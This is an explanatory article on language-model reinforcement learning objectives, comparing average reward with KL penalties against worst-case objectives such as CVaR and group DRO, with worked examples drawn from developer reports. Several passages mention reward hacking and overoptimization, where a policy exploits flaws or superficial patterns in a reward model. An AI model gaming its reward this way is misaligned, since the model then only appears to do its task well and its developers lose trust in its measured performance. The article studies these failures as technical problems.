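# Why language model developers train for average reward rather than worst-case performance

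## The objectives compared: average reward, regularizers and worst-case training

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge by learning to predict text. Developers then tune them by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. They nearly always aim for a high average score over many prompts and responses. Statisticians, economists and control theorists have long studied objectives that emphasize the worst cases instead, and a number of papers have adapted these to language models. Reports of large training runs seldom mention such objectives. The question is whether developers keep to the average because the alternatives fail on technical grounds or because commercial competition gives little reason to use them.

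### How reinforcement learning tunes a model

A pretrained language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and so, token by token, to every possible response to a prompt. Viewed as a probability distribution over responses, the model is called a policy, written π. Tuning repeats a cycle in which the training program draws a batch of prompts from a dataset, the model samples a response to each, and each response gets a number, the reward. For some tasks the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. For others it comes from a reward model, a second network trained on pairs of responses in which a person or another AI system has marked the better one. The training program then updates the policy's parameters to make the responses that scored well more probable.

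Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the update as the product of the direction in parameter space that makes a response more likely and a number for how good the response was. Most algorithms measure this number against a baseline, such as the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt. If those average 5, a response with a reward of 7 becomes more likely and one with a reward of 3 becomes less likely. Over many steps, this raises the mean reward of the batch, which serves as an estimate of the mean over all prompts and responses.

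### The standard objective

In full, the usual training goal is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here x is a prompt from the dataset D, y is a response sampled from the policy, r(x,y) is its reward, and 𝔼 is the average over both prompts and responses. The reference model π_ref is a fixed earlier version of the model, usually the one from before reinforcement learning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. For a response that is eight times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, this log is log 8, or about 2.1. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalizes the divergence.

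Lambert derives the solution, which shows how much β matters. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β). If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by one point, the better one ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1.

The KL penalty is used because a reward model only approximates what people want. If a policy trains against the reward model for long enough, measured reward keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimization. Its symptoms, in Lambert's account, include repeated text, sudden switches of language and too many special characters. Any term or rule that limits how far or how fast the policy moves is a regularizer. The KL penalty is the most popular one in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as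 of 2026, although Lambert adds that many recipes for reasoning models switch it off.

The penalty is also an average, so it does not change how the objective trades good outcomes against bad ones. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, fold it into the reward to get a regularized reward, r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The objective is then the mean of this single quantity. That makes it risk-neutral, meaning that a policy that always earns 5 ties with one that earns 10 half the time and 0 the other half. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, likewise criticize safety constraints that limit average harmfulness, because very safe responses can offset harmful ones.

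### Min-max and group objectives

A worst-case objective, or min-max objective, replaces the single distribution D with a set of candidates 𝒬, the uncertainty set, and judges a policy by the member on which it does worst:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big].$$

The formula's effect depends on 𝒬. If 𝒬 contains only D, the formula reduces to the average. If 𝒬 is very broad, training may concentrate on situations that will never arise. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) warn in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that such sets can produce overly pessimistic models.

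Their own remedy is to build 𝒬 from groups that the developer names in advance. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) assumes that the training data are a mixture of m known groups and lets 𝒬 contain every possible mixture of them. Although there are infinitely many mixtures, only the m groups need checking, because a policy's score on a mixture is a weighted average of its scores on the groups, and a weighted average cannot fall below its smallest term. The worst mixture is therefore always a single group, and the objective reduces to minimizing the loss of the worst-off group. Sagawa and colleagues defined this objective for classifiers. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models, with data sources such as coding or mathematics as the groups and, for reinforcement learning, the negative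 of the reward as the loss.

Suppose a developer must choose between two models and has scores for three equally large groups of prompts:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 90 | 90 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Model B | 65 | 65 | 60 | 63.3 | 60 |

A scores 6.7 points higher than B on average reward, but 30 points lower on the worst-group score that group DRO uses. Group sizes affect only the average. If the third group supplied just a tenth of the prompts, A's average would rise to 84 and B's to 64.5. The average would favour B only if the third group made up more than about 45% of all prompts.

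A developer can also combine the average and worst-case objectives. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) contains an objective that gives weight 1 − χ to the average loss and χ to the worst group's loss. With the scores above, B beats A once χ passes roughly 0.18, a fairly small weight, although this threshold depends on how badly A does on group 3.

### Conditional value at risk

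Conditional value at risk (CVaR) needs no named groups. It comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, used it to reduce the risk of a portfolio; *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023), a survey, lists "Expected Shortfall" and "Average Value-at-Risk" as other names for it. For rewards, fix a fraction α. Let q_α(R) be the α-quantile, the smallest value that at least a fraction α of outcomes do not exceed. Then

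$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, R \;\big|\; R \le q_\alpha(R) \,\big],$$

the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Take ten equally likely rewards: 1, 3, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 10. Their mean is 6.3. The 20% quantile is 3, and CVaR at 20% is the mean of the lowest two, which is 2. If the best reward went from 10 to 100, the mean would jump to 15.3 and the CVaR would still be 2.

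There is an equivalent form that looks quite different:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \min_{\xi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, \xi R \,\big], \qquad 0 \le \xi \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha}, \quad \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1.$$

CVaR is the minimum average reward that an adversary could produce by changing the probabilities of the outcomes, if the new probabilities must sum to one and none may exceed its old value by more than a factor of 1/α. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) gives the same formula for costs, with a maximum in place of the minimum. In the example α is 0.2, so the adversary can multiply a probability by at most 5. It lowers the average most by raising the probabilities of rewards 1 and 3 from 0.1 to 0.5 each, which leaves zero for the rest. The average is then 2, as before. At α = 1 the adversary can change nothing, so CVaR is the plain mean. As α shrinks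 towards 0, CVaR approaches the reward of the worst outcome. A tail objective is any goal that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes in this way, whether through CVaR or a full min-max.

(The two forms agree exactly only when the cut falls cleanly. At α = 25% in the example, the quantile formula averages 1, 3 and 5 and gives 3, whereas the reweighting form counts the 5 only in part and gives 2.6. Krokhmal, Uryasev and Palmquist, in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, note that the simple conditional mean is right for continuous distributions, and that CVaR is in general a weighted average of the quantile and the outcomes beyond it. Rewards from a pass/fail check, which take only two values, are the extreme case.)

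To train on CVaR, Chaudhary and colleagues rank the responses in a batch by reward and compute the update from the lowest fraction α. Liu and colleagues avoid the ranking by using another identity, in which CVaR is the largest value over η of η − (1/α)·𝔼[max(η − R, 0)]. They train a small network to predict the threshold η. For the ten rewards above, η = 3 gives 3 − 5 × 0.2 = 2, as before.

### What the worst case is taken over

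The standard objective averages reward over prompts and sampled responses. The reward model already includes an average over people. Many different reward models would fit the same preference data about equally well, so a developer can also average over several of them. The developer can replace any one of these averages with a worst case and keep the others.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) takes the minimum over all prompt distributions within a distance ρ of the training distribution. It keeps the KL penalty and still averages over responses. Its main distance is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so ρ = 0.1 lets an adversary move a tenth of the total probability from the best-served prompts to the worst-served. With five equally common prompts that score 9, 8, 7, 6 and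 2, the average is 6.4 and this worst case is 5.7. A policy can do well on this objective and still give a terrible answer once in a thousand tries, as long as its average on each prompt is good.

Liu and colleagues address that gap by applying CVaR to the responses for each prompt and then averaging over prompts. They attribute this objective to Chaudhary and colleagues, whose definition instead pools all prompts and responses and averages the worst fraction of the whole. Suppose a hard prompt yields rewards of 2 or 4 and an easy one 8 or 10, all equally likely. CVaR at 50% is 5 when computed for each prompt and then averaged, but 3 when pooled, because both outcomes in the lower half come from the hard prompt. Unlike the per-prompt version, the pooled version therefore shifts training towards hard prompts.

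Training also averages over people, which is easier to miss. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model fitted to everyone's preferences learns a mixture of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the population. In their demonstration, most users wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted concise ones; the tuned model wrote positive reviews and ignored concision. This averaging happens before reinforcement learning starts, so changing the later objective cannot undo it while a single reward model supplies the scores. *MaxMin-RLHF* instead fits a separate reward function to each group and maximizes the lowest group reward, less the KL penalty.

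Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, take the worst case over reward functions. They train five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and score each response by the mean of the five scores, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance. Suppose the five models score one response 8, 8, 8, 8 and 3, and all score another 6. The first response ranks higher by the mean, 7 to 6. The second ranks higher by the minimum, 6 to 3, and by the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, 6 to 5. Training still maximizes the average of these scores over prompts and responses.

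### Risk aversion and robustness

Tail objectives address both risk aversion and robustness, which the literature often conflates. Risk aversion is a dislike of spread in outcomes whose odds are known. A developer who knows exactly which prompts users will send and how the responses will score is risk-averse if they prefer a certain score of 5 to an even chance of 0 or 10. Robustness is protection against being wrong about the odds. Medical questions might turn out to be 1% of traffic or 20%, and even a developer who is indifferent to spread has reason to guard against a wrong guess. Chow and colleagues make the same distinction, between variability of the cost and sensitivity to modelling errors.

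They also prove that the two coincide in one case. In a multi-step decision problem, an adversary can distort the transition probabilities, as long as the distortion factors along any path multiply to at most a budget η. The worst expected cost the adversary can cause equals the CVaR of the undistorted cost at level 1/η. Minimizing the average cost of the worst 5% of outcomes is therefore mathematically equivalent to minimizing the worst-case expected cost when the probability of any path may be understated by up to a factor of 20. The proof applies to that particular uncertainty set. It does not cover an ensemble of reward models, which changes the scores of outcomes but not their probabilities.

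A language model developer can compute the policy's sampling probabilities exactly, so CVaR over the responses to one prompt is mainly risk aversion. The real uncertainty is about which prompts users will send and whether the reward measures what people want. Pooled CVaR gives some protection against a change in the mix of prompts, but only while no kind of prompt becomes more than 1/α times as common as it was in training. It gives no protection against kinds of prompts missing from the training set, because reweighting the data cannot add them. For errors in the reward, developers already have the KL penalty, which provably acts as a hedge against a worst-case reward function. The case that regularizers are sufficient protection rests on this result.

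## What developers say they train with

Since 2025 several developers have removed the KL penalty from parts of their training, and none reports replacing it with a worst-case objective. The best evidence comes from the technical reports for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, gives its formulas in *Kimi K2* (2025) and *Kimi K2.5* (2026), and Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University give theirs in *GLM-5* (2026). Lambert's 2026 lecture, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, covers Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model from 2025.

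The formulas in these sources average over prompts and sampled responses, but they use different regularizers. Some penalize the model being trained for its distance from another model, as the KL penalty does. Others clip or mask updates to limit how far the model drifts from the copy that generates its training responses.

| Model | Charges for distance from | Limit on drift from the sampling model |
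| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | a fixed reference model | clipping |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | the previous policy | only that charge |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | the previous policy | masking |
| GLM-5 (2026), reasoning stage | nothing | masking and clipping |
| GLM-5 (2026), agent stage | nothing | masking |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | no fixed reference model | masking |

### A reference model that moves

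For each prompt, the program that trains Kimi K2 samples K responses from the previous policy π_old, the version of the model from the last iteration. It then adjusts the new policy π_θ to minimize the average, over prompts x and sampled responses y, of

$$\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)}-\big[r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big]\right)^2.$$

Here r̄(x) is the mean reward of the K responses and τ is a positive constant. The squared term is zero when the log-ratio equals (r − r̄)/τ, so the formula sets a target for how much more or less likely each response should become. Suppose τ is 1 and half the responses to a maths problem are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The target is then to make each right response about 1.65 times as likely and each wrong one about 0.61 times as likely.

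*Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* treats this method as a series of KL-regularized problems, each solved approximately. An exact solution would multiply the old probabilities by exp(r/τ) and rescale them to sum to one, which gives factors of 1.46 and 0.54 in the example. Moonshot's formula uses the mean reward instead of rescaling.

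The penalty limits each step but not the total distance from the original model, because the reference moves with the policy. Taking n exact steps with the same rewards multiplies the original probabilities by exp(n·r/τ) and rescales them. The standard objective gives the same result with a fixed reference model and β = τ/n. Ten steps at τ = 1 therefore lead to the same policy as β = 0.1, which permits very large shifts in probability.

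In Kimi K2.5, Moonshot applied the penalty to individual tokens and set it to τ times the squared log-ratio. Liu, Liu and colleagues prove that half the squared log-ratio, used as a loss, has the same gradient as the KL divergence when the responses come from the current policy. So the K2.5 term is close to a KL penalty whose reference model is the previous policy. Lambert writes that the recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. That is accurate for a fixed reference model, but the K2 and K2.5 formulas do penalize moving away from the previous policy.

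To keep K2 from losing earlier abilities, Moonshot also adds a separate loss on hand-picked, high-quality text. The model then keeps learning from good examples while reinforcement learning pushes it towards a limited set of tasks.

### Why GLM-5 has no KL penalty in its reasoning stage

GLM-5's reasoning stage covers mathematics, science, code and problems that need tools. It uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each response against other responses to the same prompt. The training program samples 32 responses per prompt, a judge marks each one right or wrong, and the program subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Zhipu's developers started from a version with a KL term and removed the term "to accelerate RL improvement".

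Because GLM-5's training divides by the standard deviation, it does not exactly maximize the average pass rate. On a prompt that the model solves with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Leaving aside clipping and sampling noise, the training maximizes the average of 2·arcsin(√p) over prompts. A prompt with 1 success in 32 attempts gets about 2.9 times the weight of one with 16, and so does a prompt with 31, whereas a tail objective would favour only the hard prompt.

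Other developers give similar reasons for dropping the penalty. Lambert, who co-wrote TMax, a recipe for training terminal agents, reports that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered reward, so the final recipe sets the penalty's weight, β, to 0. Liu, Liu and colleagues note that the developers of DAPO, an algorithm for tasks with automatic checks, also suggested removing the penalty to improve performance. By contrast, they note, ProRL keeps the penalty for long-run stability and periodically resets the reference model.

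Lambert's broader explanation is that automatic checks are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models, so the penalty is less necessary. This is his interpretation; Zhipu's developers mention only speed. It also would not cover all of GLM-5's training. After the reasoning and agent stages, GLM-5 goes through a general stage for tasks such as writing, translation and role-play, in which learned reward models supply some of the scores. Zhipu's developers acknowledge that one kind of reward model they use there is more susceptible to reward hacking, where the policy exploits superficial patterns in the score. They give no separate formula for this stage, so it is unclear whether they kept a KL penalty where it would matter most.

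A KL divergence returns at the end of GLM-5's training, in a stage called on-policy distillation. The model generates responses, and each token's score is log(π_teacher/π_θ), where π_θ is the model being trained and π_teacher is the final model from an earlier stage. Averaged over the model's own responses, this score is minus the KL divergence from the teacher, so raising it pulls the model back towards its earlier versions. Zhipu uses distillation to recover skills that later stages had weakened.

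Moonshot distils Kimi K3 in a similar way. It merges nine specialist models, one for each combination of three task domains and three levels of reasoning effort, into a single model, according to *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes by Diogenes and Oratis. Moonshot also caps the teacher's reward signal to limit its variance, according to arxiviq's newsletter summary, also titled *Kimi K3*. Such a cap reduces noise in training and gives no extra weight to prompts on which the model does badly.

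### Masking and clipping

The copy of the model that generates responses and the copy that receives the updates should be identical, but in practice they differ. Developers often run generation and training on different software, and GLM-5's generation uses 8-bit arithmetic. Agent tasks can also take so long that the training program updates the model several times before one response is finished. Even small differences can matter a great deal. Zhipu's developers found that a non-deterministic version of the operation that picks which earlier tokens the model attends to caused drastic degradation after only a few training steps.

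The standard protection is the clipping in PPO (proximal policy optimization), a 2017 algorithm. The training program computes the ratio between a token's probability under the model in training and its probability under the sampling model. It stops an update that would push the ratio further outside a fixed interval. Masking also uses an interval but drops every update for a token outside it. With limits of 0.8 and 1.28, the clipping values for GLM-5's reasoning stage, the two rules behave as follows:

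| Ratio | Reward of the response | PPO clipping | Masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | above the group mean | no update | no update |
| 1.5 | below the group mean | lowers the probability | no update |
| 0.5 | above the group mean | raises the probability | no update |
| 0.5 | below the group mean | no update | no update |

Clipping and masking differ in the two middle rows. Clipping keeps updates that would bring the token back towards its sampled probability, while masking discards these too, because a ratio far from 1 suggests that the sample no longer represents the model in training. Moonshot says it uses masking in K2.5 because differences between training and generation software make the drift worse, and it found the mask essential for stability in long tasks with many tool calls. A mask cannot pull a token back, but K2.5's penalty on the log-ratio does. GLM-5's agent stage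 instead discards responses that began under too old a version of the model.

GLM-5's reasoning stage handles two sources of drift separately. The training software and the generation software can give a token different probabilities even with the same parameters, so a mask drops any token for which the ratio of the two probabilities is below 0.5 or above 2. PPO clipping then limits the change that comes from learning.

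Ratios can also mislead when probabilities are small. A token whose probability goes from 0.0001 to 0.0003 has a ratio of 3, although the model's behaviour has hardly changed, while one that goes from 0.5 to 0.6 has a ratio of only 1.2. Lambert describes a newer method, DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimization), that masks tokens by an estimate of total variation instead of by ratio. For a single token, this estimate is the difference in probability, which is 0.0002 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

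### How TRPO replaced a maximum with an average

PPO's predecessor was TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015. They started from a worst-case guarantee. If J is a policy's true performance and L is an estimate of it made with data from the old policy, then

$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{new}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi_{\mathrm{new}}) - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

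where s is a state and C a constant. In a language model, a state is a prompt plus the tokens written so far. The guarantee depends on the state where the policy has changed most, so following it would mean bounding the KL divergence at every state. Schulman and colleagues judged this impractical because there were too many constraints, and their algorithm bounds the average KL divergence over sampled states instead.

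"Trust Region Policy Optimization" limits the average size of a policy update across states because limiting the maximum was computationally impractical for most problems. The paper compared the two limits on cart-pole, a small control problem where the maximum could be enforced. The version with the maximum learned somewhat more slowly, and the paper concluded that the average had a similar effect. This is one of the few cases where a standard method's original paper explicitly explains why it replaced a worst case with an average, though the explanation concerns the size of policy updates rather than the reward.

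Because masks apply to each sampled token separately, they are in one respect closer to the original theory than an average KL constraint is. But they too only limit how the policy changes, so a policy can stay within the limits at every step and still end up with very low rewards on one kind of prompt.

### Where worst cases enter

Developers handle rare failures mostly through the training data, the reward and tests on the finished model. One common method is to add red-team prompts to the training set, which testers write to provoke bad behaviour. This changes the distribution D, but the objective is still an average over it. If red-team prompts make up 5% of the training set, a one-point drop in average reward on them is cancelled by a gain of about 0.053 points on everything else.

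Zhipu's developers also select for difficulty, keeping mathematics and science problems that the previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models could. This gives hard prompts more weight, as pooled CVaR does. But CVaR would reselect the worst outcomes in every batch as the model changed, whereas Zhipu's developers filter the problems before training and then average over the ones they kept.

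Some safety methods instead maximize average reward while keeping expected harm, the average of a harm score, at or below a limit. Suppose the score runs from 0 to 10 and the limit is 0.1. A model that scores 0.1 on every response meets the limit exactly, and so does one that scores 10 on 1% of responses and 0 on the rest. Chaudhary and colleagues criticized limits on expected harm for this weakness. A limit on the average harm of the worst 1% of responses would distinguish the two models, because that average is 0.1 for the first and 10 for the second.

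Developers also guard against errors in the reward. Moonshot scores K2.5's responses with several alternative rubrics to reduce reward hacking, and Zhipu combines fixed rules with two kinds of reward model in GLM-5's general stage. Both methods resemble the ensembles that Coste and colleagues tested, but neither company describes using the lowest score. Zhipu describes "blending" the signals, which suggests a weighted combination, where a high score from one source can make up for a low score from another.

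Filters and release tests come closest to worst-case reasoning. A filter that blocks harmful outputs checks each response separately, so good responses cannot make up for a bad one. But the filter changes what users see, not the training goal. A release test can lead the developer to delay or retrain a model, but it informs a choice among a few finished candidates rather than shaping each training update.

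Moonshot's tests of Kimi K2 show that such checks can find common failures but will miss many rare ones. The company used an open-source tool to generate attacks on the model, covering topics from self-harm to chemical weapons, and combined each topic with strategies such as repeated attempts to break the model's refusals. It generated three prompts for each combination, or six where the test ran in both English and Chinese. A model that fails on 10% of attempts of a given type will pass all three of three independent attempts 73% of the time.

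### What the reports leave open

The developers of Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 give reasons for many of their choices, such as adding a mask, dropping the KL penalty or capping response length. They do not discuss CVaR, group DRO or any other tail objective, even to reject it, when they describe their objectives. No developer of a large model appears to have published an explicit reason for avoiding tail objectives, so any explanation is an inference, even when good experimental evidence supports it.

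A published formula does not fully show what a developer trained for, because the objective also depends on the dataset D, which developers rarely publish in full. If a developer raised the share of the worst-performing task in D every day, this would be a rough, manual version of group DRO, but the formula would still show an ordinary average over D. Zhipu's training system for agent tasks can adjust each task's share automatically. Its developers say this is meant to balance data collection across tasks, and their description does not suggest that the weakest task gets more weight, but they do not publish the rule for adjusting the shares.

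Much less is known about the closed laboratories. In 2022, OpenAI published the objective for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, including its KL penalty and an extra term that preserved abilities from pretraining. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish comparable formulas for their current flagship models. They may well maximize average reward as Moonshot and Zhipu do, since the main algorithms are public, but this is a guess based on what other companies do. System cards, the safety documents released with models, usually omit even the formula for average reward, so a card that does not mention a tail objective is not evidence that the developer doesn't use one.

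## The view that regularizers already provide enough robustness

Developers may not use tail objectives because their regularizers already give enough protection. The KL penalty is mathematically equivalent to a hedge against a worst-case reward, even though it is written as an average, so a developer who uses it may gain little from adding a tail objective. The equivalence is well established, but its influence on developers' choices is an inference.

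### The adversary in the KL penalty

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved that training with any of a broad class of regularizers is equivalent to training against an adversary who alters the reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, identified which alterations the KL penalty protects against. Both results apply to multi-step decisions, but a single prompt is enough to show the idea.

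Suppose an adversary sees the policy π and then subtracts an amount Δ(y) from the reward of each response y. A negative Δ(y) raises the reward. The adversary may choose any Δ for which 𝔼_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1, where 𝔼_ref is the average over the reference model's responses and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;=\; \min_{\Delta:\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[\exp(\Delta/\beta)]\le 1} \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,r-\Delta\,].$$

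The proof has two steps. The first shows that no permitted Δ costs the policy more than β times the KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{\pi}\right] \le \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big] \le 0.$$

The first inequality holds because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, and the second follows from the limit on the adversary. The second step finds a permitted Δ that reaches this bound exactly, Δ = β log(π/π_ref). This Δ respects the limit because the average of π/π_ref over the reference model's responses is 1. It reaches the bound because the average of Δ over the policy's responses is, by definition, β times the KL divergence.

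Maximizing the penalized reward is therefore a worst-case objective, with an uncertainty set made of reward functions. Take a prompt with two possible responses, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and β is 1. The best policy gives A a probability of 0.731 and B 0.269. The adversary's best reply is to subtract 0.380 from A and −0.620 from B, which leaves both responses with a reward of 0.620. Other policies have a lower worst case:

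| Policy | Average reward | Average after the adversary's changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 1 | 0.307 |
| A 73.1%, B 26.9% | 0.731 | 0.620 |
| Reference model (50/50) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A and B tie because every response has the same altered reward at the optimum, which Brekelmans and colleagues compare to the indifference of players in a game-theoretic equilibrium. Husain and colleagues emphasize a related fact, that the regularized policy is optimal for the adversary's reward without a penalty. This means little in the example, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are equal. The more important result for a developer is that no other policy has a higher guaranteed average reward.

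The set of permitted changes is also sensible because it allows larger reductions for rarer responses. If the reference model gives a response with probability p, the adversary can subtract at most β·log(1/p) from its reward. At β = 0.1, this is 0.07 for a response that the reference model gives half the time and 1.4 for a one-in-a-million response. A reward model usually sees few rare responses in training, so its scores for them are the least reliable. The guarantee also holds for any policy, not just the best one. At β = 0.05, a model with a mean measured reward of 7 and a KL divergence of 20 still has a mean reward of at least 6 after any change in the set.

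### Pessimism over reward models and Bayesian updating

A developer could also write down a set of plausible reward models, all consistent with the preference data, and look for the policy that does best under the least favourable one. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, show that this goal, too, reduces to a KL term. They score a policy by its gain over the reference model, minus the usual penalty. For a single reward model r, the best policy π_r has probabilities proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β), and its score is

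$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[r]=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

In the example with A and B, the score is 0.620 − 0.5 = 0.120. The least favourable reward model is the one with the lowest score, so the pessimistic choice is the candidate policy closest to the reference model. This argument finds the best policy for each reward model and then picks the worst reward model. Reversing the order gives the same result only if the set includes every weighted average of its members. If the set contains two reward models, one that scores A 1 and B 0 and one that does the reverse, the best worst-case policy is the 50/50 reference model, which is not the best policy for either reward model.

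The KL divergence in this result is the reverse of the usual penalty, because it averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's. If the reference model gives a certain kind of answer 1% of the time and the new policy never does, the usual divergence can be as low as 0.01, whereas the reversed one is infinite. The usual penalty mostly discourages new behaviour, while the reversed one discourages dropping old behaviour. The closest match in the published recipes is Moonshot's extra loss on hand-picked text for Kimi K2, which also grows without limit as the model's probability for that text falls towards zero. That loss measures distance from the text rather than from a reference model.

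Fisch and colleagues tested their method on summarization, using preference data that they had skewed so that longer summaries won between 20% and 80% of comparisons. They compared it with DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a reward model, and with IPO, a variant of DPO. The methods performed similarly on unbiased data, but the new method did significantly better on biased data. Part of the gain comes from using an explicit reward model, so the KL term does not account for all of it.

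*RL with KL Penalties is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) also defends the penalty, as part of the right objective rather than a patch. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response and discards everything else the model learned. With it, the optimal policy has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales. The reference model is the prior and exp(r/β) is the evidence. But the analogy depends on β. At β = 0.1, one extra point of reward counts as evidence of 22,000 to 1, and a developer who picks β for its benchmark results has no reason to think one point is that informative.

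### Changes outside the adversary's set

The adversary can change rewards but not the mix of prompts, because the limit on Δ applies to each prompt separately and the training objective then averages over the dataset D with fixed weights. If medical questions are 1% of D but 20% of real use, the guarantee covers only the mix in which they are 1%.

The KL penalty can even widen gaps between prompts. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the penalty coefficient β is 0.2. On a prompt that the reference model answers correctly 25% of the time, the best policy is correct 98% of the time. On a prompt that the reference model answers correctly 0.1% of the time, the best policy is correct only 13% of the time. Always answering correctly requires a KL divergence of at least log 4, or 1.4, on the easier prompt and log 1,000, or 6.9, on the harder one. Group DRO would shift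 training weight towards the harder prompt, while the KL penalty penalizes improvement there more heavily.

The set also leaves out some ordinary disagreements between users. Suppose a minority has the opposite taste in the earlier example, so that A is worth 0 to them and B is worth 1. The adversary would have to subtract 1 from A and add 1 to B, which would make 𝔼_ref[exp(Δ/β)] 1.54, over the limit. These users get an average of 0.269 from the tuned policy, less than the 0.5 they would get from the reference model. Raising β doesn't bring this change into the set, because equal and opposite changes to two equally likely responses exceed the limit at every β. A higher β helps these users by keeping the policy nearer to the reference model, but it also reduces the benefit for the majority.

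Most of the common flaws in reward models also fall outside the set. If a reward model overrates long answers by one point and half of the reference model's answers are long, the adversary can correct only 0.07 points of the error at β = 0.1. The KL penalty protects well against reward errors only when they affect unusual responses.

### Why the optimum favours spread

The value of the penalized objective at its best policy is

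$$\max_\pi\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

Brekelmans and colleagues show that this number lies between the reference model's mean reward and its highest reward. The number is risk-seeking with respect to the reference model's outcomes. A reference model that always scores 5 and one that scores 0 or 10 with equal probability both have a mean of 5, but at β = 1 the formula gives 5 for the steady model and 9.3 for the variable one. When rewards vary little, the value is roughly the mean plus the variance divided by 2β, whereas a risk-averse objective would subtract a variance penalty. The risk-averse counterpart, −β log 𝔼_ref[exp(−r/β)], gives the variable model only 0.7.

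This is compatible with the worst-case result because the adversary can only exploit a policy's departures from the reference model. When the reference model's outcomes vary widely, tuning can make the good ones more common. That is harmless if the high scores are genuine. But suppose the reference model gives one strange response once in a thousand attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10 and everything else 0. At β = 1, the best policy gives the strange response 96% of the time. The guarantee covers true rewards for this response as low as 3.1. If its true reward is 0, the guarantee doesn't cover the error, and the policy earns almost no true reward.

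### Heavy-tailed reward errors

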